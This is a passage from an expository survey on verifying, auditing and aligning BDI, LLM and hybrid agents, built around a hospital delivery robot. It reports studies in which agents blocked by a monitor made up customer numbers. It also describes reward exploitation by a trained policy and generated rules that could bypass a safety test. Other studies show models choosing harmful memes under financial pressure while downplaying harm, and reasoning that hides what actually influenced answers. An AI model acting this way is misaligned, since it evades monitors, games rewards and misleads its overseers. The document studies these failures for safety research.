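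*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) presents a logic for checking whether an agent's plan library is good enough for a task. It considers only strategies in which every action follows from one of the agent's plans, given its goals and beliefs. In the paper's example, two players compete to carry a piece of gold to a depot. One player has a winning strategy if it has plans for moving, collecting and depositing, but its opponent may win if the plans for collecting are missing. Such a proof shows that some way of choosing among the plans succeeds, but a trained component may choose differently.

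A component that keeps learning also makes the agent harder to verify. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes translating a BDI agent automatically into a probabilistic model for the checker PRISM. In the simplest such model, a Markov chain, the chances of moving from one state to the next are fixed. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) warns that a Markov chain may no longer fit if the agent selects plans in a more complex way. This clearly applies to a selector whose preferences shift with every delivery, and the designer would have to fall back on the minimum over all strategies or check the agent again.

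To work out what a soft plan guarantees, the designer can assume that the policy may choose any sequence of the moves available to it. In Jason-RL, a context condition on the move into the laboratory enforces the alarm rule from the start of training. The designer has to test by experiment any property that depends on how well the policy performs, such as reaching the end of the corridor.

A component that writes plans changes the agent's program. AJPF searched only the runs of the old plan library, so its result no longer applies once a rule is added. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an agent must be verified again whenever its plans change, but an hour of model checking is impractical for a robot waiting beside a broken lift. The paper suggests that re-verification may be unnecessary when a new action achieves the same effects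 as the one it replaces, but leaves open exactly when this is so.

### Permitted actions in a forbidden order

Ciatto and colleagues do not let a language model invent actions, which may look like enough to keep a generated rule within bounds. Suppose the robot's permitted actions include `wait_for_all_clear`, which ends when no alarm is sounding, and the model writes this rule for the courtyard:

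```
+!other_route(S) : holding(S)
   <- go(courtyard); go(laboratory); wait_for_all_clear; hand_over(S).
```

Limiting a plan to a list of allowed actions does not guarantee their order. For example, a plan can use only listed actions and still have the robot respond to an alarm by driving into the laboratory and waiting there for it to end. The limit allows all 24 orders of the plan's four steps, but the robot waits before entering in only 12 of them.

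Even with the two middle steps swapped, a new alarm could start just after the wait. The designer can close this gap by replacing `go(laboratory)` on the model's list with the goal `!entered(laboratory)`, so that generated rules can make the agent enter only through the test at the door. The designer must then also reject any generated rule that handles `!entered(laboratory)` itself or deletes the belief `alarm`, because either would bypass the test using only ordinary AgentSpeak.

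### Shields that suspend an intention

A shield enforces a property while the agent runs, so it can deal with plans that nobody has verified. In 2023 Ferrando and Cardoso added shields to AgentSpeak that made a plan fail as soon as it was about to violate its property. At the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, Ferrando and Cardoso, in *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, presented a version that suspends the intention and resumes it later. For the hospital robot, a programmer might write:

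```
@shield(globally(not +alarm))
+!delivered(S) : holding(S) & not alarm
   <- go(main_corridor); go(laboratory); hand_over(S).
```

When the interpreter picks this plan, it attaches the shield to the intention and starts recording events, which are the beliefs and goals that the agent adds or removes. If the record includes `+alarm`, the property no longer holds and the interpreter suspends the delivery. To determine automatically what must happen before the delivery can continue, it finds the first event at which the record violated the property. It then requires every event from that point on to be reversed, by removing beliefs that were added and restoring those that were removed. Here the robot waits for `-alarm`.

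The requirement can be stricter than necessary. If, between the alarm and the suspension, the robot also comes to believe that the lift has failed, the delivery may stay suspended until the lift is repaired, even if the robot doesn't need the lift. Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that the conditions may include unnecessary parts, and that sometimes no suitable condition exists.

The example also needs `not alarm` in its context condition, because the shield's record starts empty and does not include an alarm that was already sounding. A suspended robot stops where it is, so if the alarm starts while the robot is inside the laboratory, the shield keeps it there, and getting it out requires a separate plan rule. These shields monitor beliefs and goals but not actions, because the effects of actions are often impossible to undo and differ too much between applications for a general method of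 recovery.

A shield applies to the whole intention, which is useful for hybrids. If a hand-written delivery plan has a shield and calls `!other_route(S)`, the formal rules extend the shield to whatever plan the interpreter picks for that subgoal, including one that a language model has just written. The prototype doesn't yet do this automatically. A script inserts the checks into the plans before the agent starts, so a new plan would have to go through the script too.

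The evidence is the prototype and one example. An assistant agent is booking a dentist's appointment for 15:00 when its user reports that the time is no longer free. The shield suspends the booking until the user's other plan falls through, and the booking then goes ahead. Ferrando and Cardoso omit the proofs for lack of space, but one detail of the rules needs them. A resumed shield keeps its old record, which still contains the event that broke the property. If the rules are read literally, a property of the form "this must never happen" would stay broken, and the interpreter would immediately suspend the intention again, though the prototype evidently avoids this. The design also assumes that the agent observes every relevant event, so an alarm that the robot doesn't hear has no effect.

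### Checking a plan before the agent adopts it

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, check plans written by a language model before an agent makes its first tool call. Their agents handle airline bookings, shop orders and office files. People first turn the written policy into formulas, with a language model producing a draft for them to correct. One airline rule allows a cancellation only after a check that no part of the trip has been flown:

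$$\forall c:\text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c':\text{NoFlown}.\;\; c' \prec c \,\wedge\, c'.\text{id} = c.\text{id} \,\wedge\, c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

A formula can require, for example, that every call that cancels a reservation come after a call that checked the same reservation and returned "true". This restricts the order of actions, which a list of permitted tools cannot do.

The language model writes its plan as a graph of states, with a tool call on each transition and conditions that decide between branches. A program translates the plan and the formulas for Dafny, an automated verifier. Dafny checks that every tool receives valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. Dafny rejects the plan because it skips the check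 for flown segments, even though all of its tools are available and it looks sensible. The model can try again up to eight times.

A language model then carries out the task, using the plan as a guide. It may depart from the plan, so a monitor checks each tool call against the same formulas and blocks any call that would violate them. He and colleagues tested the system with four language models on 207 tasks and recorded no violations. None of the other safeguards they tested kept more than 93 per cent of tasks free of violations in any setting.

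The monitor is what brought the violations down to zero. He and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 0 |

In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans built from reusable parts passed verification, so most of the remaining violations probably happened because the model didn't follow its plan. A BDI interpreter carries out a rule's steps as written, so verifying a rule would be more useful there, although other intentions could still interfere. He and colleagues did not try a BDI interpreter, but their system has a strict mode that allows only the transitions in the plan.

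The perfect score shows that the system enforces its formulas, but it is weaker evidence that the formulas capture the airline's policy. The monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation, so a working monitor should produce zero violations. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

The verified plans seem to help more with completing tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, an agent without safeguards completed 52 per cent of the airline tasks within the rules, while Soteria completed 88 per cent. On long tasks with files and documents, the agent without safeguards completed 30 per cent, but only 12 per cent within the rules, compared with 19 per cent for Soteria. Soteria cost about two and a half times as much on the airline tasks because it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

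### Guarantees from types and ontologies

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents Agentic Redux, a software architecture that lets language-model agents only propose changes to a shared state. An ordinary program, the meta-agent, can read the whole state and accepts a proposal only if the resulting state satisfies every invariant (a statement that must always be true).

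In Sterling's introductory example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase is affordable alone, but if each agent looks only at its own part of the state, both may go ahead and overspend by $5,000. The meta-agent would approve the first purchase and refuse the second.

A human expert writes an ontology, a formal description of the things, processes and roles in a field of work, and a language model derives the agents' roles and the invariants from it. Using the typed lambda calculus, a mathematical model of programming languages, Sterling proves that if the first state satisfies the invariants, so does every state the system can reach. The proof treats the language models' replies as an arbitrary sequence of data, much as AJPF treats percepts as arbitrary, so it holds even for mistaken or hostile replies. Sterling provides working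 code for two fields, the billing of drug tests and the disclosure of software vulnerabilities.

The theorem guarantees only that nothing forbidden happens. A meta-agent that refused every proposal would satisfy it without doing anything useful. The meta-agent also enforces an invariant exactly as written, even if the invariant is badly written.

The proof relies on the meta-agent being the only thing that can change the state, which holds for billing but not for a robot. "The robot is never in the laboratory during an alarm" can become false without any proposal, because a fire can set off the alarm while the robot is inside. The invariant would have to refer to what the system controls, such as never approving an entry while it has an alarm on record. This is again a guarantee about the system's decisions given its beliefs.

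### What a plain LLM agent can be given

Soteria and Agentic Redux have no BDI interpreter, so a designer can put firm limits on an LLM agent without one. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of such methods in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that checks before execution can cover every run, but mostly need a finite workflow specified in advance. One tool checks workflows of up to 5,000 steps in under a second, but it cannot check a plan the agent has not yet made. Monitors can handle such plans, but their guarantees cover only one or a few steps.

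Blocking bad actions one by one may also leave the agent unable to finish its task. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". In their study, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, they tried others, such as making up customer numbers. The study tested only two small open-weight models on one benchmark. Another system in the review, Agent-C, steers the model to a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 84 to 100 per cent and task completion from 66 to 71 per cent. These results and those of Soteria, which appeared after the review's search, suggest that the tax depends on whether the agent has another action available after one is blocked.

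All of these methods need a correct formal statement of the rule. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into a formal language were syntactically valid 96 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 25 per cent of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34 per cent. Newer models may well do better than these old ones, but a checker cannot detect a mistranslation because it works only from the formula. The BDI programmer who writes the alarm rule for AJPF also risks stating it wrongly.

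Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as very low, mostly because each depends on one or two studies in a narrow setting. They also excluded systems in which a language model plays a minor part in a classical program, which leaves out many hybrids.

A BDI agent's decision-making is a finite program, so a checker can show that the agent will make progress, given stated assumptions, as well as stay within limits. A monitor around a language model can't guarantee progress. Dennis and colleagues proved that a satellite would eventually believe it was holding its position, provided that it received a plan and the plan worked. For an LLM agent, Soteria can prove that a plan doesn't get stuck, but not that the model will follow it. A hybrid keeps the BDI advantage only for behaviour that doesn't depend on a learned choice or a newly written rule.

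None of these studies compares how predictable a hybrid, a plain BDI program and a plain LLM agent are on the same tasks, in any of the three senses. The case for hybrids rests on what a checker can prove about each design. Forecasting has the least evidence behind it. A short plan library is easy to read, but none of these studies tested whether people who had read one could predict what the agent would do. Researchers could test this by having ward staff write down each robot's next move before an errand, then counting how often the staff were right.

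## Auditability: whether the record shows why the agent acted

Suppose sample 17 reaches the laboratory late, and an investigator wants to know why the hospital robot took the service lift. A log records events, such as the robot entering the lift at 19:42. An explanation gives a reason, such as a blocked corridor. A reason is operative if it produced the action, so that the robot would have done something else without it. An explanation may give the operative reason or only a plausible one.

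The record alone does not show whether a stated reason produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which deals with models that turn camera images into movements, distinguishes between faithfulness that one can judge from recorded reasoning and faithfulness that one can establish only by intervening. If someone changes "keep to the lane" to "turn right" in the model's reasoning and the vehicle still keeps to its lane, the reasoning did not produce the action. A reason that did produce the action can still be a bad one, so *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats whether a model's reasoning is valid separately from whether the model relied on it.

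### What a BDI trace contains

This is part of a trace from an evening when a bed blocks the corridor and a porter soon moves it:

| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beliefs added | `holding(sample17)`, `working(service_lift)` |
| 2 | Belief added | `blocked(main_corridor)`, from the camera |
| 3 | Goal added | `delivered(sample17)` |
| 3 | Plan selected | Lift rule |
| 3 | Action | `go(service_lift)` |
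| 4 | Belief removed | `blocked(main_corridor)` |
| 5 | Action | `go(laboratory)` |

The table is both a log and an explanation, because the interpreter could select the lift rule only if the rule's context condition held. To check that the blocked corridor was the reason for this choice, the investigator can delete `blocked(main_corridor)` from a copy of the belief base at time 3 and repeat the selection. The interpreter then selects the corridor rule. The trace must contain the whole belief base at time 3, or enough events to rebuild it, for this test to work, because `not blocked(main_corridor)` holds only if the belief `blocked(main_corridor)` is absent.

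The trace does not contain the programmer's reasons for writing the rules. The lift rule may require a blocked corridor because patients need the lift, or the programmer may have copied the rule from another building. The trace also can't establish that there was a bed in the corridor, so the investigator needs the camera image to check.

### AgentSpeaX: explanations from execution traces

Two methods from 2026 turn such traces into answers. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, have a Jason agent report its actions, goals, beliefs and selected plans to a separate program while it runs. A person or another agent can then ask why the agent took a step at a given time. The program looks for the goals that the step served, the beliefs that allowed it or ruled out an alternative, and any preference between plans that were both applicable. For the lift, the answer would contain roughly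 this:

```
Why go(service_lift) at 3?
goal           delivered(sample17)                at 3
condition met  holding(sample17)
               & blocked(main_corridor)
               & working(service_lift)            at 3
not met        holding(sample17)
               & not blocked(main_corridor)       at 3
```

The last entry is the context condition of the corridor rule, which Jason tried first because it comes first in the library. The time stamps matter because the interpreter doesn't test a context condition again after selecting a rule. A nurse who sees a clear corridor at time 5 may think the robot made a mistake, but the answer refers to what the robot believed at time 3, when it committed to the lift.

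If two rules had been applicable, Jason would have selected the one that came earlier in the file. AgentSpeaX reports a preference only when the trace records one separately, so it does not present the order of rules as something the agent valued.

The method does not yet fully cover rules triggered by a change of belief, and it ignores built-in commands whose effects nobody has described. The rule that makes the robot drop a delivery when the ward cancels is triggered by a change of belief and uses such a command. AgentSpeaX might therefore be unable to explain why the robot dropped the delivery, which is one of the questions a hospital is most likely to ask.

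Winikoff and colleagues evaluated the method on one case, a robot that searches for rubbish and carries it to a bin. They asked why the robot had picked up the rubbish at time 2. The printed part of the answer lists five goals, two conditions that held and one that did not. The answer matches the program, but a goal name such as `ensure_pick_rec` would mean little to a nurse. They translated the trace by hand because the software that extracts it automatically was not finished. They did not test the answers on users.

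The best evidence about users comes from an earlier version without time stamps. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends that version to questions of the form "why this instead of that?" In its example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why?" has six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two factors, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using that to borrowing one.

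Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the shorter answers and that these led to more trust and a stronger sense of understanding. But explanations in general had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. These results concern people's impressions of the agent. An investigator also needs to find the right cause, and reading an explanation can increase someone's trust in the agent even if they haven't found that cause.

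### Ex-Plan: why the lift and not the corridor

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, also answer contrastive questions, but return the events that ruled out the alternative. If the investigator asks why the robot did `go(service_lift)` rather than `go(main_corridor)`, the method takes four steps:

1. It finds the plan that produced the action, here the lift rule.
2. It searches the library for plans that contain the alternative action. If there are several, it takes the one whose conditions are most like those of the actual plan. Here it finds only the corridor rule.
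3. It lists the conditions that the alternative plan requires and the actual plan does not. Both rules need the delivery goal and `holding(sample17)`, which leaves `not blocked(main_corridor)`.
4. It searches backwards from the moment of selection for the last event that made this condition false. This is the camera's report at time 2.

The record shows that the camera reported an obstacle, the interpreter selected the lift rule, and the robot went to the lift. The investigator therefore knows which camera image to check.

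Davies and Esfandiari tried the method on three small programs in their own simple interpreter, asking one question about each. The method found why a household robot ordered beer instead of fetching one, why a cleaning robot skipped the dining room, and why a car turned left. These demonstrations used cases where the answer was known, and they did not involve users or report an error rate.

Such a trail may also leave out the reason a passenger would want to hear. In the car example, the car ruled out a right turn because it had removed its belief that the route went right, and it had removed that belief because of a traffic report. Ex-Plan can follow the chain back to the report only if the trace links each change of belief to the plan that made it.

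Davies and Esfandiari list further conditions. The trace must include facts the agent derives from other beliefs as well as those it stores directly. If both plans were applicable, the interpreter must have recorded why it chose one. The method also assumes that the plan library does not change after the agent starts.

### ChatBDI: asking the agent in ordinary language

Hospital staff are unlikely to type queries about `go(service_lift)`. *Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) presents ChatBDI, which puts a language model between people and Jason agents. An intermediary agent first sends the other agents plans for reporting their vocabulary and plan libraries, so developers don't have to change the agents' source code.

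When a person types a sentence, ChatBDI uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, to compare it with the agent's beliefs and triggering events. If nothing is similar enough, it tells the person that the agent has not understood. Otherwise, a language model works out whether the person is stating something, asking a question or requesting an action, and adapts the closest match to fit the sentence. The agent receives the result as an ordinary agent message. The language model also turns the agent's messages into sentences.

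The BDI program still holds the beliefs, goals and plan library, and still chooses the plan. But ChatBDI's explanations describe the plan library rather than what the agent did on a particular run. If someone asks how the robot handles deliveries, the agent returns its delivery rules and the language model describes them. It might say that the robot uses the corridor when it is clear and the lift when it is not. This is true, but it doesn't establish what happened at 19:42.

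The language model may also leave out a condition or add a reason that sounds right, such as that the lift is faster. Gatti and colleagues themselves list distortion of the agent's intent among the risks of this design. They did not measure how often it happens, because their test covered only the translation from human language into agent messages:

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Find the closest belief or trigger | 82.9% |
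| Identify the type of message | 63.6% |
| Write exactly the right content | 25.2% |
| Get both type and content right | 17.5% |

The averages cover several small models and a range of randomness settings. The best model identified the type of message more than 90 per cent of the time, and the best score for content was 45 per cent. Some errors were only misplaced capitals or quotation marks, which a simple program could correct. The first figure comes from 3,435 trials, but the dataset has 229 sentences, so each sentence apparently counts 15 times.

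An error that turns a request for information into a statement is particularly awkward for an audit. Gatti and colleagues show this happening to a sentence that uses the word "tell" to make the request. If an investigator writes, "Tell me whether the main corridor is blocked," the robot might receive the statement `blocked(main_corridor)` and add it to its belief base, and the question would then have changed the robot's next route. Jason tags the belief with its source, so the trace would at least show where it came from.

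Winikoff and colleagues plan to connect AgentSpeaX to ChatBDI, so that the language model would phrase an explanation computed from the trace. This would remove the confusion between what is in the plan library and what happened in the run. The model's wording could still be wrong, so an investigator should see the original factors next to it.

### Where the chain of reasons breaks in a hybrid

In a hybrid agent, a developer can trace an action back to a plan, and the plan to beliefs, until they reach the output of a learned component. The information worth storing at that point depends on what the component does.

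| Break | What to record | What the record can prove |
|---|---|---|
| A trained policy chooses a move in a soft plan | Policy version, the observations it received, its value for every permitted move | This policy preferred this move in this situation |
| A language model judges that a belief satisfies a context condition | Model version, both sentences, the answer and its confidence, the results for other rules | The agent used the rule because the model accepted this pair of sentences |
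| A language model writes a plan rule | Model version, prompt, settings, full answer, rejected answers, time the rule entered the library | The rule came from this answer, and these alternatives were available |

For a soft plan, the investigator can load the stored policy, give it the same observation and confirm the move. The investigator can also remove the trolley from the observation and see whether the policy still turns left. This can show that the trolley was a reason for the turn. It won't provide the kind of reason the lift rule has, because the policy's values combine everything the reward measured, and the trace contains no statement that the robot turned to protect a patient.

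A judgement about sentences is easier to review because a person can read both sentences and check whether the model was right. If NatBDI accepts "a bed stands near the lift" as evidence for "the main corridor is blocked", a reviewer can see the mistake. The Utah agent of Lawton and colleagues matches plans in a single prompt, so it leaves no pair of sentences to review.

Confidence scores are of limited use in an audit. In the crime-investigation agent of Deconto and colleagues, the recorded score proves which rule the agent had to follow, but not that the score was reliable.

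When a language model generates a plan rule, most of the chain stays intact. Winikoff and colleagues warn that plans from language models may weaken traceability because they lack a stable symbolic structure. Their warning applies to plans in free text, but the system by Ciatto and colleagues stores ordinary AgentSpeak rules. If the robot crosses the courtyard, the trace still shows the goal, the rule and the beliefs that made the rule applicable. It doesn't show why the rule says `go(courtyard)`. If a programmer wrote the rule, the investigator could ask them, and they might remember. A language model will also answer, but its answer is new text written after the event.

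The prototype by Ciatto and colleagues can delete or overwrite generated rules, so the rule that the robot followed may no longer be in the library after an accident. Ex-Plan, which assumes a fixed library, could then search the wrong set of plans. The developer can prevent this by logging every addition and deletion and rebuilding the library as it stood when the interpreter chose the rule.

Saving the prompt without the answer is not enough either, because the same prompt may produce a different rule the next day, and the model's provider may withdraw it.

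### Written reasoning in LLM agents

A plain LLM agent often writes a paragraph of reasoning before each tool call. For many tasks, this reasoning is more detailed than anything in a BDI trace, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether it contains the reason the agent acted.

In one case from *Project Ariadne* (2026), the experimenters forced an agent to start its reasoning from the premise that humans do not affect the climate. Its final answer was nearly identical to the original (similarity score 0.97). The paper concludes that the agent used its reasoning to justify an answer it already had. Another possibility is that the agent noticed the false premise and corrected it later in the same reasoning, in which case the later part did affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found the opposite pattern across 45,000 samples from three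 reasoning models. Hints inserted into the reasoning reliably changed the answers, although, as the title indicates, the models did not acknowledge this influence.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested the link between reasoning and action in an agent that had to move unlocked files to an archive and never touch a locked one. Occasional messages announced that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work this out from the history. Without written reasoning, two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, broke the rule in 22.8 and 15.2 per cent of their attempts to move or delete a file. With reasoning, they broke it in between 1.4 and 4.8 per cent.

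The experimenters then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether a certain file was locked at the start, and swapped the reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, neither model moved the locked file. With the reasoning from the history in which the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. When the experimenters kept the reasoning and changed the history instead, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. In this task, the written reasoning affected what the models did, and it had more influence than the history it was supposed to be based on.

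When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. The models apparently followed the conclusion about what to do rather than the stated fact. This also makes the reasoning harder to use in an audit, because an investigator who reads "the file is unlocked, so I will move it" would naturally take the first half as the reason for the move. In a BDI program, making the corresponding change to the belief in a context condition changes the selection every time.

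The effect also varied by model. When a file's lock had changed since the start, swapped reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B. Both are small models from one developer, so these results are a weak guide to the leading models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

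### Checking reasoning and beliefs before the agent acts

*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVER, a method that aims to improve the record while the agent is still deciding. A language model writes several lines of reasoning in different styles and selects two to audit for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular arguments and contradictions. The model then rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the audit, for up to ten rounds, before it commits to an answer.

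On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, 81 per cent of SAVER's lines of reasoning had no detected fault, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Yuan and colleagues call this an improvement in faithfulness, but they define a faithful step as one that the available evidence supports. That is closer to what *Measuring AI Reasoning* calls validity, since a well-supported step may still have had no influence on the answer.

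Their own results give some reason to doubt that the recorded reasoning affects the answers. Removing the repair stage raised the average number of faults from 0.37 to 1.56, but the share of exactly correct answers barely changed, from 43.7 to 44.0 per cent. Individual answers may have changed in both directions, so this does not prove that the reasoning had no effect, but if faulty steps often led to wrong answers, one would expect accuracy to fall. The auditor also relies on the same language model, and the same audit procedure supplies the scores.

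*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of LLM agents often cannot find out what changed an agent's belief, why the agent asserted something at a particular moment, or which source was responsible. In the proposed design, each belief is a separate entry that records its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source, and a score for how open the belief is to manipulation. A language model proposes changes to these entries, and a filter rejects a large change that has little evidence behind it and appears to exploit a weakness, such as susceptibility to flattery.

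The hospital robot's belief base already tags sources, but the design by Li and colleagues would record more. Suppose three other robots report that the corridor is blocked, and all three are repeating one camera's mistake. An ordinary belief base would list three sources. This design also checks whether the sources are independent, and gives their agreement less weight when they are not.

In a test with 1,013 cases of deception involving text and images, the prototype reduced the share of responses that a language model classified as unsafe from 68 to 8 per cent, while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of harmless cases. This is evidence that the filter works, but it doesn't show that the stored beliefs explain what the agent does next, which is what an auditor needs to know. Li and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that an extra belief layer can be brittle and accumulate its own errors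 when it reduces a complicated situation to short statements.

### Whether the model relies on its belief base

A defender of plain LLM agents can argue that if a model's written reasoning may not be what caused its action, the contents of a hybrid's external belief base may not be either. The belief base could state that the corridor is blocked while the language model chooses a route based on something else in its prompt or on habits it acquired in training. The record would then look like a BDI trace but would not reliably show why the agent acted.

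The objection does not affect an AgentSpeak interpreter, which can select a plan only by testing the belief base, but it does affect designs in which a language model reads the beliefs and picks the action. Mouseli and Moayedi gave their models an accurate table of every file's location and lock just before the command, with no written reasoning. The models still often moved a file that the table listed as locked. The share of attempts that broke the rule fell from 49 to 32 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 40 to 16 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. When the models wrote their own reasoning, the shares were 6 and 4 per cent.

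The models attempted more than twice as many moves with the table as without it, so it clearly affected what they did. Still, the result shows that a correct record in the prompt does not guarantee an action that fits it.

To find out whether a particular agent relies on its belief base, an experimenter can vary the belief and the rest of the prompt independently:

| Belief base | Rest of the prompt | Route if the agent relies on the belief base | Route if it relies on the rest |
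|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Suggests blocked | Lift | Lift |
| Blocked | Suggests clear | Lift | Corridor |
| Clear | Suggests blocked | Corridor | Lift |
| Clear | Suggests clear | Corridor | Corridor |

The middle two rows are the informative ones. A log from normal operation contains mostly the first and last rows, where the belief base agrees with everything else, so even a perfect match between recorded beliefs and actions proves little. The experimenter should repeat each combination, because the model's choices vary at random, and should also change an irrelevant belief to check whether any edit would have the same effect. An agent may reasonably respond to the conflict by checking the corridor again, so the test needs to count these checks as well as the routes taken.

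The swaps by Mouseli and Moayedi have this form but use written reasoning instead of the belief base. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran part of such a test by disabling their engine's update, after which the agent kept listening at the doors. None of these studies has run the full test on a BDI agent whose language model chooses the actions.

Even a good result would be an average over many cases. To investigate one late delivery, the hospital would have to save the complete prompt and the model version, change the belief about the corridor, and rerun the decision several times. If the robot still takes the lift, the recorded belief did not cause that choice. For the most important actions, the designer can avoid this experiment by having the interpreter test the belief and letting the language model choose only among the plans that pass.

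## Alignment: whether explicit goals keep an agent to what people want

An agent is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its users and the people it affects want, including in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose the hospital gives its robot the goal of delivering as many samples per shift as possible. The robot spends the night on routine samples from the nearest ward and leaves an urgent one from the far wing until morning. The hospital could have proved this beforehand with a model checker, and the trace records the reason the robot acted on for each trip. The robot is predictable and auditable but not aligned, because the staff wanted the urgent sample delivered first.

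An LLM agent might instead work out from the label that the sample is urgent and take it straight to the laboratory. But nobody could have been sure in advance that it would, and its record doesn't establish why it did.

### The argument from explicit goals

The claim that a BDI program helps with alignment has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent stores its goals in a readable form.
2. The stored goals govern what the agent does.
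3. People can read the goals and correct them.
4. People can therefore catch an error of purpose before it does much harm.

*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) argues that explicit goals limit an agent's freedom to plan and replan, whereas people can only infer a language-model agent's goals from its behaviour. In the paper's example, an agent that books flights searches every route within a certain corridor and then stops, so it never sends anyone from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome.

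In a plain BDI program, the interpreter acts only on stored goals, so the premises mostly hold. In a hybrid, each can fail:

| Case | Stored goal | What governs behaviour | How people could catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soft plan exploits its reward | Correct | The reward used in training | By watching the robot, then retraining it |
| A language model misreads a request | Wrong | The stored goal | By comparing the goal with the request |
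| A language model invents a goal | Nobody asked for it | The stored goal and its generated rules | By reading the rules before the robot uses them |

Suppose the designer of a soft plan for crossing the corridor wants the robot to keep its distance from patients. The reward is −1 for every move, +2 for every move that ends at least a metre from anyone, and +20 for reaching the far end. Crossing an empty corridor in ten moves earns 30 points. Driving up and down it for 100 moves earns 100, so without discounting, a well-trained policy will put off crossing for as long as it can. The stored goal, `corridor_crossed`, is correct, but the policy's moves depend on the reward. The goal is still useful, because a hard plan can check after a minute whether the robot has crossed and stop the policy if it hasn't.

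Dignum and Dignum describe an agent that misreads a request. When asked for an appointment with a particular person, who is unavailable, it books one with somebody else. A hybrid could make the same mistake if its language model translated the request as `appointment(cardiology)`. As with the robot that delivers the wrong sample, a check against the stored goal would not catch the error.

A language model can invent a goal with a harmless-looking name. When writing a courtyard rule, for example, it might add the subgoal `path_cleared` and a rule for it that uses the permitted action `announce` to tell visitors to leave the building. A reviewer has to read the rule as well as the name to catch this, and may have only seconds to do so.

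### Models that write their own desires

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models write about their goals when money conflicts with ethics. Ten models played investors in internet memes. In each round, a model read about a real event, chose a meme and a community to post it in, and filled in a form with its beliefs, desires and intention. There was no BDI interpreter. Some memes were harmful, such as those containing slurs or false claims about a public figure, and the instructions warned that moderators might remove them. In the high-pressure condition, a model had to reach a financial target to stay in the market.

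All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 10.4 to 19.3). The rate for GPT-5.1 rose from 39 to 61 per cent. The change began in the first round, before the models had made any losses.

Several models also mentioned harm less often in their stated beliefs when under pressure. GPT-5.1 mentioned a concern in all 9 of its harmful meme choices without pressure, but in only 6 of 14 under pressure. These counts are too small to give precise rates, and one of the ten models mentioned harm more often under pressure. A comparison on 92 memes is more convincing. Models called 81 of the memes harmful when judging them outside the market, but acknowledged harm for only 49 under pressure in the market.

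The desires on the form were more informative than the beliefs. Under pressure, the models put earning karma, the simulation's currency, at the top of their priorities from the start, so someone reading the forms would have had a warning. This supports the idea that readable goals help people catch errors. It doesn't show that the written desires caused the choices, because nobody edited a desire to see whether the choice changed.

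In another version, three models advised a client instead of investing for themselves. They acknowledged harm more often, by 12.6 points on average, but also recommended harmful memes more often, by 9.1 points.

### Norms alongside goals

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. A norm such as keeping out of the children's ward at night applies to every errand, whereas the goal `delivered(sample17)` ends with one. AgentSpeak has no separate construct for norms, so a programmer has to build them into plan rules, as with the test for an alarm at the laboratory door. If one rule lacks the test it needs, the agent can break the norm by following that rule.

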